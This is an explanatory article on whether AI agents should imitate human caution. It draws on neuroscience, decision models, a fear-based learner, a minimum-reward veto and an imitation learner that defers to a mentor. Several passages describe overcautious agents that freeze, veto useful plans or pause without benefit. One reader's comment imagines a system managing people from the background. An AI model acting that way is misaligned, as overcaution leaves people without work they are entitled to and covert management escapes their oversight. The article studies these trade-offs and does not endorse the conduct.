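# Whether human-style caution is the right design target for AI agents

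## What human-style caution is and how people slow down

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or moving money, while a person checks only some of the steps. Most current agents run on large language models. Because agents' actions have effects outside the conversation, somebody has to decide when an agent should carry on and when it should stop, check or ask. Caution here means accepting slower or unfinished work in exchange for a lower chance of harm.

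Researchers have pursued two broad ways of building caution into AI agents. One is to reproduce human-style caution, a general tendency to slow down, stop, check or ask in response to unfamiliarity, surprise or inner conflict. Attempts to do this include a learned fear signal modeled on Pavlovian conditioning. The other is to write an explicit risk-sensitive rule that chooses actions based on estimated probabilities, stakes and a chosen attitude to risk, often using a formal risk measure that gives bad outcomes extra weight.

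Suppose an agent is clearing out a company's old files and finds a folder in a format it has never seen. If it had human-style caution, it would pause and ask because the format is unfamiliar. An agent following an explicit rule would instead estimate how likely the folder is to matter, how bad losing it would be, and how disruptive it would be to ask someone. It might then delete the unfamiliar folder without asking because a backup exists, but stop before deleting an ordinary one that holds the only copy of the payroll.

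Either way, the agent needs a trigger, the signal that switches it from ordinary to cautious action. It also needs a fallback action, which is what it does while being cautious, such as waiting, leaving things as they are, or stopping safely. Very often the fallback is deferral, in which the agent hands the decision to a mentor, meaning a person or another trusted decision-maker.

The appeal of copying human caution depends on the belief that it works, so it matters what that caution consists of. It looks odder in laboratory studies than in everyday life.

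### Novelty, surprise and not knowing

"People slow down when things are unfamiliar" runs together several conditions that come apart.

Novelty is the degree to which a situation is unlike anything in the agent's experience or training, while surprise is the violation of a prediction. Wessel and Huber (2019) illustrate the difference with two examples in *Frontal cortex tracks surprise separately for different sensory modalities*. A zoo visitor who sees an unknown exotic animal encounters something highly novel but hardly surprising, because people expect to see such animals at a zoo. Someone who finds a familiar shirt in the fridge is very surprised, even though the shirt isn't novel.

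Detecting novelty and detecting surprise also require different mechanisms, as Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre point out in *Novelty or Surprise?* (2013). To detect novelty, a system has to check its memory for an earlier encounter. To detect surprise, it has to make a prediction and compare it with the outcome. Past experience shapes the prediction, but the system doesn't have to search through that experience again. An agent with a large memory but no predictions could therefore detect novelty but not surprise.

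Surprise fades with experience, and one can calculate how fast. Wessel and Huber score an odd event as

surprise = log₂ (share of odd events up to and including this one ÷ share of odd events before it)

If one of the first ten trials was odd, the share of odd trials is 0.1. An odd eleventh trial raises it to 2/11, or 0.18, and the score is log₂ 1.82 = 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1. After twenty odd events in a hundred trials, one more scores about 0.06. Even if the person has never heard or seen that last event before, it is hardly a surprise, because by then they expect odd events.

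Novelty and surprise also seem to affect behaviour differently. *Novelty is not surprise*, which fitted a learning model to people's choices in a long decision task, found that surprise changed how quickly people revised what they had learned, while novelty drove them to explore. Its finding about novelty in this task is evidence against the idea that unfamiliarity by itself produces caution.

Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty from lack of knowledge, which more information could reduce. A doctor who can't tell which of two diseases a patient has is in this state, and a test would help. By contrast, no test would help someone predict the next roll of a fair die. *The Relationship Between Uncertainty and Affect* (Anderson, Carleton and colleagues, 2019) defines uncertainty as the awareness of ignorance, and argues that ignorance a person doesn't notice is unlikely to influence what they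 think, feel or do. This applies to machines too. If a system is wrong but confident, its ignorance won't trigger its caution.

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent was trained on and those it meets in use. It is a property of the situations as a whole, so it can happen even when no single item is unusual. For example, an agent may have learned to approve invoices when one in a thousand was fraudulent and then be used where one in twenty is, even though each invoice looks just like the old ones. Out-of-distribution detection, the family of methods that flag inputs unlike the training data, may not flag any of them.

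### What sets the slowing off

An unexpected noise produces what psychologists call the orienting response. *Novelty Manipulations, Memory Performance, and Predictive Coding* describes how the eyes or ears turn to the source, the heart slows, the pupils widen and the skin's conductance changes, while ongoing thought breaks off and attention moves to the noise. In an older explanation, novelty triggers this response: the brain keeps a model of recent sounds and reacts to a sound that doesn't match it.

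Vachon, Hughes and Jones tested that explanation in *Broken Expectations* (2012). Thirty-seven students memorised lists of eight digits on a screen while headphones played spoken letters they were told to ignore. Every five trials, the voice switched from female to male or back. If newness is what distracts people, recall should be poor on the first trial, when everything about the sound is new. Recall on the first trial was no worse than on the next four. It dropped on the sixth, when the voice first changed and broke the expectation that it would stay the same.

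The effect had mostly disappeared after the first few switches. The older explanation could still account for this if both voices had become familiar, so Vachon and colleagues ran a second experiment with twenty-four students. Late in the session, after ten regular blocks of five trials, the voice changed on schedule and then changed back one trial later. Recall fell on the trial where it changed back and on the next one. The students had heard that voice for five trials only moments earlier, so only its timing was unexpected.

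Parmentier, Elsley and colleagues (2011) reached much the same conclusion in *Why are auditory novels distracting?* by separately varying how rare a sound was and how well earlier sounds predicted it. Sounds distracted people because they violated expectations and, to some extent, because they differed from the sound before, while novelty itself had no effect.

The sound experiments used short tasks and harmless sounds, so they don't rule out a role for novelty elsewhere. An influential theory of anxiety, based largely on work with rodents, describes a behavioural inhibition system that responds to novel stimuli, unexpected events and conflicts between competing actions. Anderson and colleagues describe this system as suppressing behaviour, raising arousal and turning attention to whatever is new. Human-style caution as defined above includes all three triggers, though the evidence from the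 sound experiments is strongest for surprise.

### The brake

Part of the response inhibits movement. The subthalamic nucleus is a small structure in the basal ganglia, a group of cell clusters deep in the brain that help control action. *Cortico-basal ganglia dynamics of global and selective response inhibition in humans* describes the route by which the brain stops an action. Areas of the frontal cortex send a stop signal to the subthalamic nucleus, which relays it through the output centres of the basal ganglia, and these damp the circuit that drives the motor cortex. Most of what researchers know about this route comes from the stop-signal task, in which a person prepares to respond to an arrow and on some trials has to cancel the response when the arrow changes colour.

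In *Surprise disrupts cognition via a fronto-basal ganglia suppressive mechanism*, Wessel, Jenkinson and colleagues (2016) tested whether surprise engages this brake and whether the brake interrupts thought as well as movement. Volunteers saw a string of consonants, held it in mind for two or three seconds and then judged whether a second string matched. A sound played shortly before the second string appeared. On 80 per cent of trials it was a plain tone they knew from practice, and on the rest it was a different clip of birdsong each time.

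Among the first twenty volunteers, accuracy was 77.9 per cent after the plain tone and 71.4 per cent after birdsong. Surprise scores were higher for birdsong that came before a mistake than for birdsong that came before a correct answer, though the difference was only just significant. A second group of twenty showed the same pattern, with 80 per cent after the tone and 75.4 per cent after birdsong. The researchers recorded the electrical activity of this group's brains from the scalp. These volunteers also did the stop-signal task, which the researchers used to isolate the component of the signal that accompanies successful stopping. The same component was active after birdsong in the memory task. In the fourteen people with enough errors to analyse, its strength statistically accounted for part of the link between surprise and forgetting.

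Scalp recordings don't reach the subthalamic nucleus, so the team recorded from seven people with Parkinson's disease who already had electrodes there for treatment. Activity in the nucleus rose after birdsong, and one high-frequency part of that activity rose most when a strong surprise preceded a memory failure.

An unexpected sound briefly suppresses a person's motor system, and the suppression ends before the person deliberately attends to the sound. Wessel and colleagues assembled a rough timeline from earlier work. Hearing areas can register an unexpected tone within 50 milliseconds. At about 150 milliseconds the motor system becomes harder to excite, even in muscles that have nothing to do with the task, and by 175 milliseconds this has passed. Signs that the person is deliberately shifting attention to the sound appear at 250 to 300 milliseconds. The researchers guess that the interruption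 helps people let go of what they were doing so that they can turn to the new event.

"Suppression" is a simplification. *Involuntary motor responses are elicited both by rare sounds and rare pitch changes* found small increases as well as decreases in the force people exerted after a rare sound, more like a jolt with corrections than a clean stop. Wessel and colleagues also acknowledge that their human data show only an association, and that nobody knows exactly how a movement circuit would affect memory.

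Experiments on mice supply some of the missing causal evidence, because researchers can use light to switch chosen neurons on or off. In *Causal role for the subthalamic nucleus in interrupting behavior*, Fife, Gutierrez-Reed and colleagues (2017) studied mice licking strawberry milk. A single 50-millisecond pulse that activated the subthalamic nucleus was enough to interrupt a bout of licking. A sudden sound and light also interrupted licking, but less often when the researchers had silenced the nucleus beforehand.

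In *Activation of Subthalamic Nucleus Stop Circuit Disrupts Cognitive Performance*, Heston, Friedman and colleagues (2020) gave mice a memory task in which they had to poke one of three holes, wait three seconds and poke the same hole again. An unexpected cue slowed the mice and made them fail more often, mainly by not responding at all. Silencing the subthalamic nucleus removed most of the slowing but did not change the failures. This fits poorly with the idea that one brake explains both effects in people. Activating the nucleus did produce both slowing and failures, so the brake can disrupt a task, but surprise apparently disrupts it in other ways too. Slowing down and losing one's place in a task may therefore be separate effects.

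### When slowing down helps

People did worse after a surprise in the memory task, but in other tasks they do better. Wessel and Huber had fifty-five adults respond to arrows that appeared half a second after a cue. On one trial in five, the cue contained birdsong or an odd coloured shape. These odd cues slowed people at first and reduced how often they pressed the wrong key. In *Unexpected sounds induce a rapid inhibition of eye-movement responses*, Vasilev, Ozkan and colleagues (2024) asked seventy-two people to look away from a dot that appeared suddenly, which means holding back the reflex to look at it. Unexpected sounds delayed the eye movements and reduced mistakes.

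The standard account of why a delay can improve a choice is the drift-diffusion model. It treats a decision between two options as a running total of noisy evidence. The total starts at zero, moves towards the correct option at an average rate v (the drift) and jitters with noise of size s. When it reaches +a the person makes the correct choice, and when it reaches −a the wrong one. The distance a is the evidence threshold, and raising it is what caution means in this model. The theory gives exact results:

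probability of error = 1 / (1 + exp(2av/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) · tanh(av/s²)

With s fixed at 1, this is what doubling the threshold does for evidence of different quality:

| Drift (v) | Threshold (a) | Errors | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 11.9% | 0.76 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8% | 1.93 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 45.0% | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 40.1% | 3.95 |
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% | 1.00 |
| 0 | 2 | 50.0% | 4.00 |

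With good evidence, the higher threshold removes most of the errors for a bit more than a second of extra time (if the unit is seconds). With very weak evidence, it makes the decision take four times as long and raises accuracy by five percentage points. With no evidence, the decision also takes four times as long, but accuracy stays at chance. Waiting helps only if more information arrives in the meantime, whether from outside or from rereading a file or thinking the problem through again. An agent that pauses for a minute before an irreversible step without consulting anything is in the no-evidence case shown in the bottom row.

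This suggests one explanation for the conflicting results, though none of these researchers tested it directly. In the arrow and dot tasks, the information people needed appeared on the screen around the time of the surprise, so a short delay let them take in more of it. In the memory task, they needed letters they were already holding in mind, and the interruption damaged their memory of them. But the delay cannot be the whole reason for the gain in accuracy in the arrow task, because the slowing wore off over the session while the gain persisted.

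There is some evidence that the subthalamic nucleus adjusts the threshold. *The subthalamic nucleus contributes causally to perceptual decision-making in monkeys* (Rogers, Gold and Ding, 2024) reports that electrically stimulating the nucleus changed the animals' choices and response times in ways that suggested changes in both the decision threshold and the accumulation of evidence. The review *Subthalamic control of impulsive actions* reports that stimulating the nucleus in people with Parkinson's disease can shorten deliberation and lead to worse choices.

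A person may respond slowly because their threshold is higher, because their drift is lower (they are taking in less of the evidence), or because they start weighing the evidence later. Only a higher threshold improves accuracy, and response time alone doesn't show which of the three caused the slowdown.

Slowing caused by distraction is easily mistaken for caution. People usually take longer on the trial after a mistake, which can suggest that they have learned to be careful. Notebaert and colleagues (2009), in *Post-error slowing*, made a task so hard that correct answers were rare. People then slowed after their correct answers, and they also slowed after rare, irrelevant tones. Distraction by an unusual event explains why people would slow down after getting something right, but caution doesn't. *Non-selective inhibition of inappropriate motor-tendencies during response-conflict by a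 fronto-subthalamic mechanism* takes a compatible view, in which a person's own errors are another kind of surprising event and engage the same brake as other surprises.

In *Testing theories of post-error slowing*, Dutilh and colleagues (2012) fitted the diffusion model to a very large set of word-recognition decisions and attributed the slowing after errors almost entirely to a higher threshold. Distraction and a higher threshold probably both contribute, in proportions that depend on how rare errors are and how much time people have. A longer pause by an agent therefore proves little until evaluators check whether the decisions after it are better.

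### Why so many alarms are false

Most things that startle people are harmless. Randolph Nesse, a psychiatrist who studies the evolution of disease, argues in *The smoke detector principle* (2001) that a well-adjusted defence should give mostly false alarms. People put up with a smoke detector that goes off over burnt toast because one sensitive enough to catch every real fire will also go off over some toast. Nesse applies the same reasoning to panic, vomiting, fever and pain.

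The argument is a comparison of costs. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, H the harm that an alarm would avert if it is, and C the cost of responding. Responding pays when

p × H > C

or, put differently, when p exceeds C/H. Say that running from a rustle in the grass costs 1 unit and a predator would cost 1,000. The threshold is then one in a thousand. An animal that runs from every rustle with a one per cent chance of being a predator will run a hundred times for each real one. It pays 100 units, avoids a loss of 1,000 and is wrong 99 times out of 100. An observer who counted only the errors would call it badly calibrated. The inequality also gives a definition of over-conservatism, which is caution whose cost exceeds the expected harm it prevents: the animal is over-conservative if it runs when p × H is below C.

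The conclusion is only as good as the numbers behind it, and for human reflexes those numbers come from the past. The principle assumes that, over the generations in which the reflex took shape, a false alarm did little harm (some lost energy, an interrupted meal) and a miss could be fatal. It also assumes that danger was about as common then as it is now, and that the usual response helped, as running or freezing often does against a predator. It measures harm by the effect on surviving offspring, rather than on comfort or usefulness to others. A person who panics in a lift has a threshold for alarm that would be reasonable somewhere else. Much of this has to be inferred, because nobody can go back and measure how much harm a false alarm did.

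For a software agent, none of these quantities is fixed. A false alarm may require one extra click, or it may delay a hospital's orders overnight. The harm may be zero where there is an undo button, and very large where the action causes damage that nobody can adequately repair.

### What there is to copy

"Make it cautious the way people are" could therefore refer to what triggers human caution, how people respond, or the consequences that made both worth having. A designer can adopt any of these without the others.

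To copy what makes people slow down, an agent would need to predict what a command should return, how long a job should take, or what the balance should be afterwards, and notice when the result is different. A detector that only compares each input with the training data would not do this. It would flag an unfamiliar animal in a zoo, even though people expect to see unfamiliar animals there, and miss a shirt in a fridge, because shirts are familiar.

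The human response is a brief, indiscriminate brake that acts before any appraisal. This is mostly safe for a body, because holding a hand still for a fifth of a second rarely does damage. Software often lacks an equally harmless default. An agent that stops halfway through moving a customer database can leave the records in a worse state than if it had finished or never started. If the interruption also made the agent lose its place in the task, as the birdsong made people forget some of those strings of letters, it would reproduce a defect of human caution along with its benefit.

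C and H are the hardest to observe from outside, because they show up only as the threshold C/H. A designer who copies how easily people take fright also copies a threshold that suited predators and falls. A designer who works out C and H for the agent's own job has begun to write an explicit risk-sensitive rule, so the two designs are no longer opposites. The human reflex behaves like the inequality with its values fixed in advance, which makes it fast but often wrong in conditions unlike those that fixed them. The explicit rule has to estimate the values each time, which takes time and introduces its own errors. The two can be combined, so that a failed prediction interrupts the agent and it then uses the inequality to choose what to do next.

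## Building human-style caution into an agent

People are the obvious model for a cautious machine because they are the only generally intelligent agents anyone has observed. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) start from this premise in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, noting that people cope well with conditions far from their earlier experience and explore the world fairly safely. The paper classes these abilities as robustness, which means responding safely to unexpected inputs and includes knowing what one does not know. Studying the brains that produce these abilities might show engineers how to build them, and people already have practice dealing with human-like minds.

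Mineault and colleagues also warn against copying people wholesale. People wage war, favour their own families and political allies, and rely on mental shortcuts that let others manipulate them. A faithful copy of the brain would have these faults too. Choosing an admirable person as the template wouldn't help much, since even identical twins can lead very different lives. The researchers therefore recommend copying selected traits, such as robust perception and the capacity for cooperation, guided by clear safety objectives and evidence. By that standard, a designer who wants to copy part of human caution has to show that it makes a machine safer.

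In *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel focuses more on good conduct than on the brain. He argues that designers could make even a superintelligent AI humble, cautious and multilateral. A humble system would accept that someone less knowledgeable might be right, as an undergraduate can be right about Kant when a philosophy professor is wrong. A cautious system would take a small step, pause to see how others react, and often refrain from doing what it thinks best if that would be disruptive. A multilateral system would seek approval from others, including AI systems of different designs, before acting.

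His main argument is that standard decision theory lets each agent decide for everyone, because under it any agent that judges outcome A better than outcome B should bring A about. If one agent's action is enough, A happens even when 99 out of 100 think it a mistake. Suppose A is harmful and each agent has an independent 1 per cent chance of misjudging it. With one agent, the chance that A happens is 1 per cent. With a hundred, it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. If every agent waited for a majority to approve, the chance would be close to zero, even though no agent's judgement had improved.

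Schwitzgebel also responds to the objection that a superintelligent agent could foresee the consequences of its actions and so wouldn't need caution. If there are several such agents, predicting one of them might require carrying out all of its reasoning, which a rival already working at full capacity couldn't do in time.

Schwitzgebel finds precedents for his view in Edmund Burke's preference for slow, incremental change and in ancient Daoism. A Daoist superintelligence might value people as a nature lover values wild animals, and leave them alone. A reader, Jared Harris, objected that such a system might end up preserving "natural beauty" against people's wishes, or managing them from the background. Schwitzgebel was inclined to agree. A policy of leaving people alone doesn't require an agent to consult them.

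Schwitzgebel proposes that an agent should hold back when its actions would be disruptive. This applies even if the agent knows exactly how to upend a market, for example, because it has seen that happen many times. He does not describe a mechanism that would produce this caution, and researchers who have tried to specify one have mostly worked on narrower problems.

### A fear learner beside a reward learner

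In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and learns which actions bring more of them. Most versions add rewards and punishments into one total, so a later gain can cancel an early injury. This models animals poorly, because an animal can die before the gain arrives. In *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025) gave their agent a separate memory for punishment, modeled on Pavlovian fear, in which a place or signal becomes frightening because pain tends to follow it, whatever the animal does.

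At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward R (negative if it is painful) and arrives in a new state s′. An ordinary learner handles rewards and punishments together:

δ = R + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + αδ

Q(s, a) is the estimated total of future reward from taking action a in state s, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less, α sets the speed of learning, and δ is the prediction error. Alongside this, the fear learner looks only at punishments, p = −min(R, 0), and estimates how much pain lies ahead in each state:

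V_p(s) ← V_p(s) + α(p + γV_p(s′) − V_p(s))

A weight ω between 0 and 1 combines the two into a score for each action:

score = (1 − ω)Q(s, a) + ωV_p(s), if the action is a withdrawal

score = (1 − ω)Q(s, a), otherwise

The agent picks higher-scoring actions more often. Suppose it stands in a corridor where going forward has a learned value of 0.6, backing away has 0.2, and the fear value is 0.5. With ω at 0.1, going forward scores 0.54 and backing away scores 0.23. With ω at 0.5, the scores are 0.30 and 0.35, so the agent backs away more often than not. The two scores are equal when ω is about 0.44.

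What makes the design resemble human caution is that ω can move. The agent keeps a running average, Ω, of the size of its prediction errors, and scales it to get the weight:

Ω ← (1 − α_Ω α)Ω + α_Ω α|δ|

ω = min(κΩ, 1)

α_Ω sets how quickly the average responds, and κ sets how strongly the average affects the weight. The agent gives more weight to fear when its predictions keep failing and less once it has learned its surroundings.

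Surprise therefore triggers the agent's fear, and novelty has no direct effect on it. In the simulations Ω starts at zero, so an agent in a wholly unfamiliar world has no fear until something departs from its predictions. Pleasant surprises also raise Ω, because the formula does not depend on the sign of the error. With the settings of the main simulation (α = 0.1, α_Ω = 0.6, κ = 6.5), a first painful step, with a reward of −0.1, raises ω from 0 to 0.039. Reaching the goal for the first time gives a reward of 1 and, from the same starting point, would raise ω to 0.39, making the agent ten times as wary as the painful step does.

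That simulation was a small grid with a goal in one corner and painful squares on the way, and one move in ten slipped sideways. Mahajan and colleagues ran it ten times, with 1,000 attempts in each run, and measured safety by total pain and efficiency by total steps. When ω was fixed, raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced pain but increased the number of steps. At 0.9 the agent did badly on both measures because it kept withdrawing, so it took very long to find the goal and ran into more pain on the way. The flexible agent suffered almost as little pain as the agent with ω fixed at 0.5 and needed far fewer steps.

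The agent's weight settled at 0.42 rather than falling to zero, because the sideways slips kept producing prediction errors however much the agent learned. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that a running average of errors can't separate epistemic uncertainty from chance. An agent of this kind would stay cautious around a fair die indefinitely. The fixed weights in the comparison were 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, so it also doesn't show how a fixed weight of 0.42 would have performed.

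For each environment, the team searched for values of α_Ω and κ that balanced pain and steps well. They call the resulting claim "modest": some settings ease the trade-off, though many others may not.

The team also tested agents with a constant level of fear in two other environments. In a T-shaped maze, a reward of 0.1 lay to the left and a reward of 1 lay to the right, behind painful squares with a total penalty of at least 0.5. An agent without fear went to each reward about equally often, while fearful agents increasingly settled for the small one. In a task with three routes, fixed fear weights up to 0.7 made the agent safer. Above 0.7, the agent spent so long looking for a painless route that accidental slips caused it more pain than it avoided. This excess caution made the agent less safe, and the team suggests it as a model of maladaptive anxiety.

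### Jellyfish in virtual reality

To test whether people adjust their fear in this way, the researchers ran a virtual-reality experiment with thirty adults and analysed data from twenty-eight. In each of 240 trials, a jellyfish appeared and turned one of four colours, and the person either touched it or drew back. A wrong move usually brought an electric shock. For two of the colours, the right response avoided the shock 80 per cent of the time throughout. For the other two, shocks came at random half the time during the first 120 trials, whatever the person did. After that, the right response worked equally well for all four colours.

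People received an average of 89 shocks, compared with about 120 for random choices. If fear biases people towards withdrawal and uncertainty strengthens that bias, participants should have wrongly withdrawn more often and touched more slowly while two of the colours were uncontrollable. Direct measures of choices and response times showed no such statistically significant effect. The researchers attributed this to noise and to the difficulty of telling whether a mistaken withdrawal came from fear or from trying things out.

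The evidence for flexible fear comes from comparing models. The team fitted four models to the choices: plain learning, learning with a constant leaning towards one action, a version that added a fixed fear weight, and one that added a flexible fear weight. They then estimated how well each would predict choices left out of the fitting. The flexible model did best, both on choices alone and when the models also had to account for response times. Adding the constant leaning, which for most people was towards touching the jellyfish, improved the fit most, and making the fear weight flexible gave the second-largest improvement.

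This support is fairly weak because uncertainty only fell during the session, so a fear that wore off with practice might explain the results about as well. Mahajan and colleagues say that a stricter test would also include colours that become less predictable over time.

### The dispute over whether fear adds anything

In the first round of reviews, which *eLife* published with the article by Mahajan and colleagues, one reviewer predicted that an ordinary reward learner would behave like the fear learner if each punishment counted for more. Any agent that gives punishment more weight will incur less of it. The reviewer concluded that the modeling did not justify a claim that the fear component was required. The simulations did include an ordinary learner, but only with punishments at their normal size.

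Without discounting, turning right in the T-maze is worth at most 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, compared with 0.1 for turning left. Doubling the penalty is enough to lower the value of turning right to zero or less. An ordinary learner would then turn left as well, without the separate fear memory that was meant to explain that choice.

The authors partly conceded the point. They added a passage saying that an ordinary learner with higher sensitivity to punishment might well produce similar behaviour, and that they therefore "do not argue for the necessity" of the fear system. They present it as a plausible way for a brain to implement such sensitivity, since neuroscientists know which circuits carry fear but have not reliably located a mechanism that adjusts sensitivity to punishment. They also argue that later rewards can't erase a separate memory, which gives it an added advantage.

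The reviewer also objected that a fixed weighting of fear and reward does not seem safe "in any strict sense", because a large enough promised reward will lead the agent to its death. The equations support this. With ω fixed at 0.5, going forward outscores withdrawing whenever its learned value is higher by more than V_p, and a large enough promised reward can exceed any V_p. The reviewer thought the model was useful for limiting total pain but not for avoiding instant destruction, and suggested that it might be better to discard any course of action whose losses pass a fixed threshold. The authors replied by pointing to new passages in their discussion, which do not address lethal gambles. The final version of the review omits this objection but repeats that the authors never tried a larger penalty.

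Letting ω vary doesn't fix the problem either. The weight on fear falls as predictions improve, so fear has the least influence where the agent predicts best, even if it predicts disaster. Only the ordinary learned value can then keep the agent away from the cliff.

The other two reviewers were much friendlier. One found almost no weaknesses. The other called the methods robust but asked whether conditional value at risk, a measure of an action based on the average of its worst outcomes, would produce the same caution without a fear system. The authors agreed that it could produce similar choices. They called it the correct solution to the wrong problem, because it accounts only for bad outcomes, and called fear a wrong solution to the correct problem. They added that fear better explains why people withdraw faster than they approach.

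This reviewer also noticed that the grid-world agent had learned which moves count as withdrawal in an earlier phase in the same environment, with punishments and no rewards. A real agent trained this way would have to meet a great deal of danger to learn how to avoid it. The reply was that evolution did this learning for animals. A software agent has no such ancestry, so somebody would have to specify what withdrawal means for a half-finished payment.

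The dispute gives an engineer reason to consider the paper's separate fear memory and its error-driven weight independently. The fear memory looks optional. Neuroscientists can locate fear in the brain, which gives biologists a reason to prefer the model but has no bearing on an agent that runs on a server. The error-driven weight is more interesting, because a larger penalty alone would never decrease as the agent learned. A designer could use the same running average to raise and lower the penalty in an ordinary learner, though nobody in this exchange tested that. Neither part sets a limit that holds however large the reward, so an agent that needs one has to get it from somewhere else.

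### Confusion, conflict and a veto

Surprise comes only after a prediction has failed, which may be too late. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, proposes triggers that could work earlier. In *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs* (2020), he imagines a human assistant who sometimes feels confused about what is going on or torn about what to do. In either case, Byrnes would want the assistant to do only what is clearly good or, better still, to stop and ask. He wants the same from an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a person's.

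In Byrnes's account, confusion occurs when two internal models that have both predicted well in the past make opposite predictions about the same situation. Conflict occurs when a plan combines a part with a very high expected reward and a part with a very low one. A plan is usually new as a whole, but its parts are familiar, and the system has learned how much reward to expect from each. Putting on a sock, for example, involves a hand movement, a foot movement and the thought of a warmer foot. In people, conflict between responses appears to engage the same stopping network as surprise. Byrnes thinks software could detect both confusion and conflict by monitoring the system's calculations.

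He is unsure what should happen when the system is confused, since the confusion may be about something as harmless as protein dynamics. One possibility is for the system to pause only when the confusion involves safety-critical ideas, such as its own programming or corrections from its supervisor. He has a more definite suggestion for conflict, which is to change how the expected rewards of the parts combine into a score for the whole. The score could be the minimum, mean or maximum of those rewards, or something in between.

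Say an agent has to free up space on a full disk, and each part of its plans has an expected reward:

| Plan | Parts | Minimum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compress old logs | +3, +2, +1 | **+1** | +2 | +3 |
| Delete old logs unasked | +9, +5, −5 | −5 | **+3** | +9 |
| Wipe the disk | +10, −8, −8 | −8 | −2 | **+10** |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each rule selects a different plan. The maximum selects the worst plan because it has one attractive feature. The mean selects deletion because its benefits outweigh its one bad part. The minimum scores each plan by its worst part, so a single bad part can rule a plan out. This is what Byrnes means by conservatism, and it requires no separate conflict detector.

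A veto can also stop nearly everything. If compressing the logs scored −1 because it would keep a colleague waiting, the plan's minimum would drop to −1 and the agent would do nothing, leaving the disk full. The risk grows with the length of the plan. If each part has an independent 5 per cent chance of a spurious negative score, a 20-part plan has a 36 per cent chance of avoiding a false veto, and a 50-part plan only 8 per cent.

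Byrnes raises this worry himself. A detector or a veto needs a threshold, and he doesn't know how to set one that lets the system work without missing important things. He adds that doing nothing must always count as acceptable, or the rule fails when every plan is bad. One reader suggested a more active fallback, in which the system keeps its options open, gathers information and talks to the people concerned. Byrnes answered that he meant a system nobody trusts yet, and agreed that freezing forever would eventually be a bad strategy for an AGI, as it is for people. Another reader thought that a system forbidden any chance of a negative outcome might be paralysed, and suggested making it averse to losses instead. *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2022) develops formulas based on a similar idea, which replace the strict minimum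 with a softer one for agents with several competing objectives.

The veto also differs from the human model. Byrnes guesses that people's brains push the parts of a thought towards agreement, which is why picturing a hated dictator being kind to his dog can make the dictator seem slightly less hateful. A person who dwells on the benefits of deleting the logs may start to care less about the loss, until there is no conflict left. Under the minimum rule, the −5 stays the same however much the agent considers the benefits.

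The agent hesitates, though, only if one of its intuitions supplies the −5. Byrnes assumes that designers can first give the system a set of intuitions like those of a helpful person. If none of them is sensitive to the fact that the logs are the only record of last year's sales, deleting them causes no conflict or hesitation. He describes the proposal as speculative and does not provide an implementation.

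### An imitator that asks when unsure

A designer could also copy people's behavior without modeling the thinking behind it. An imitation learner watches a mentor and predicts what the mentor would do next. If the mentor is careful, an accurate imitator will be careful too, but an inaccurate one may blunder in situations it has never seen the mentor handle. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that hands the decision back to the mentor when it can't tell what the mentor would do.

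The learner begins with a list of possible models of the mentor and a prior weight for each, and raises the weight of those that predict the mentor's choices well. At each step it keeps only the leading models, meaning every model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. For each action it then takes the lowest probability that any leading model gives. Three models of a mentor who handles customer complaints might look like this:

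| | Reply | Escalate | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Model C | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Lowest | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |

The lowest values add up to 0.7. The learner replies with probability 0.5, escalates with probability 0.2 and asks the mentor with the remaining 0.3. It never deletes a complaint on its own, because two leading models predict that the mentor wouldn't.

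Here the learner asks the mentor when its leading models disagree, which tracks epistemic uncertainty more closely than a running average of errors does. If the mentor chooses at random and every leading model has the odds right, they don't disagree, so the learner doesn't ask. It also doesn't ask in an entirely new situation if all the leading models agree on what the mentor would do.

Cohen and colleagues prove several guarantees without assuming that the world ever resets, so they cover a driver with only one car to crash. The first limits how much the learner asks:

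expected sum over all time of (probability of asking)³ ≤ |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12)

Here |A| is the number of available actions and w is the prior weight on the true model of the mentor. Because the sum is finite, the probability of asking must shrink towards zero. A second theorem shows that the true model stays among the leading ones forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. When it does, the learner never gives an action a higher probability than the mentor would. So an event that would be extremely unlikely with the mentor in charge stays unlikely with the learner in charge, as long as an action's effects don't depend on who chose it.

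The team also ran a toy example in which a travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, each of whom leaves if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. The learner had about half a million possible models of the agent. In twenty runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked her for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client left. Most steps involved no client, so it asked on roughly 4 per cent of the real requests.

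The proven guarantee is far weaker than the simulation results. With 17 actions, α at 10⁻¹⁴ and equal prior weights, the bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which places no limit on a run of 32,768 steps. The guarantee about unlikely events is also weak, because if a disaster becomes a million times rarer under the mentor, the bound for the learner shrinks by far less than a factor of a million.

Two assumptions matter more than the loose numbers. The first is that the list of models includes the mentor, which the researchers concede is unrealistic for a real person in many settings. The second is that designers can set α well below w. To do this, they must estimate the unknown true model's starting weight, and the paper offers no general method for that. A smaller α makes the true model more likely to remain under consideration, but it also lets in more conflicting models, so the learner asks the mentor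 more often.

### Why staying close to a human model can fail

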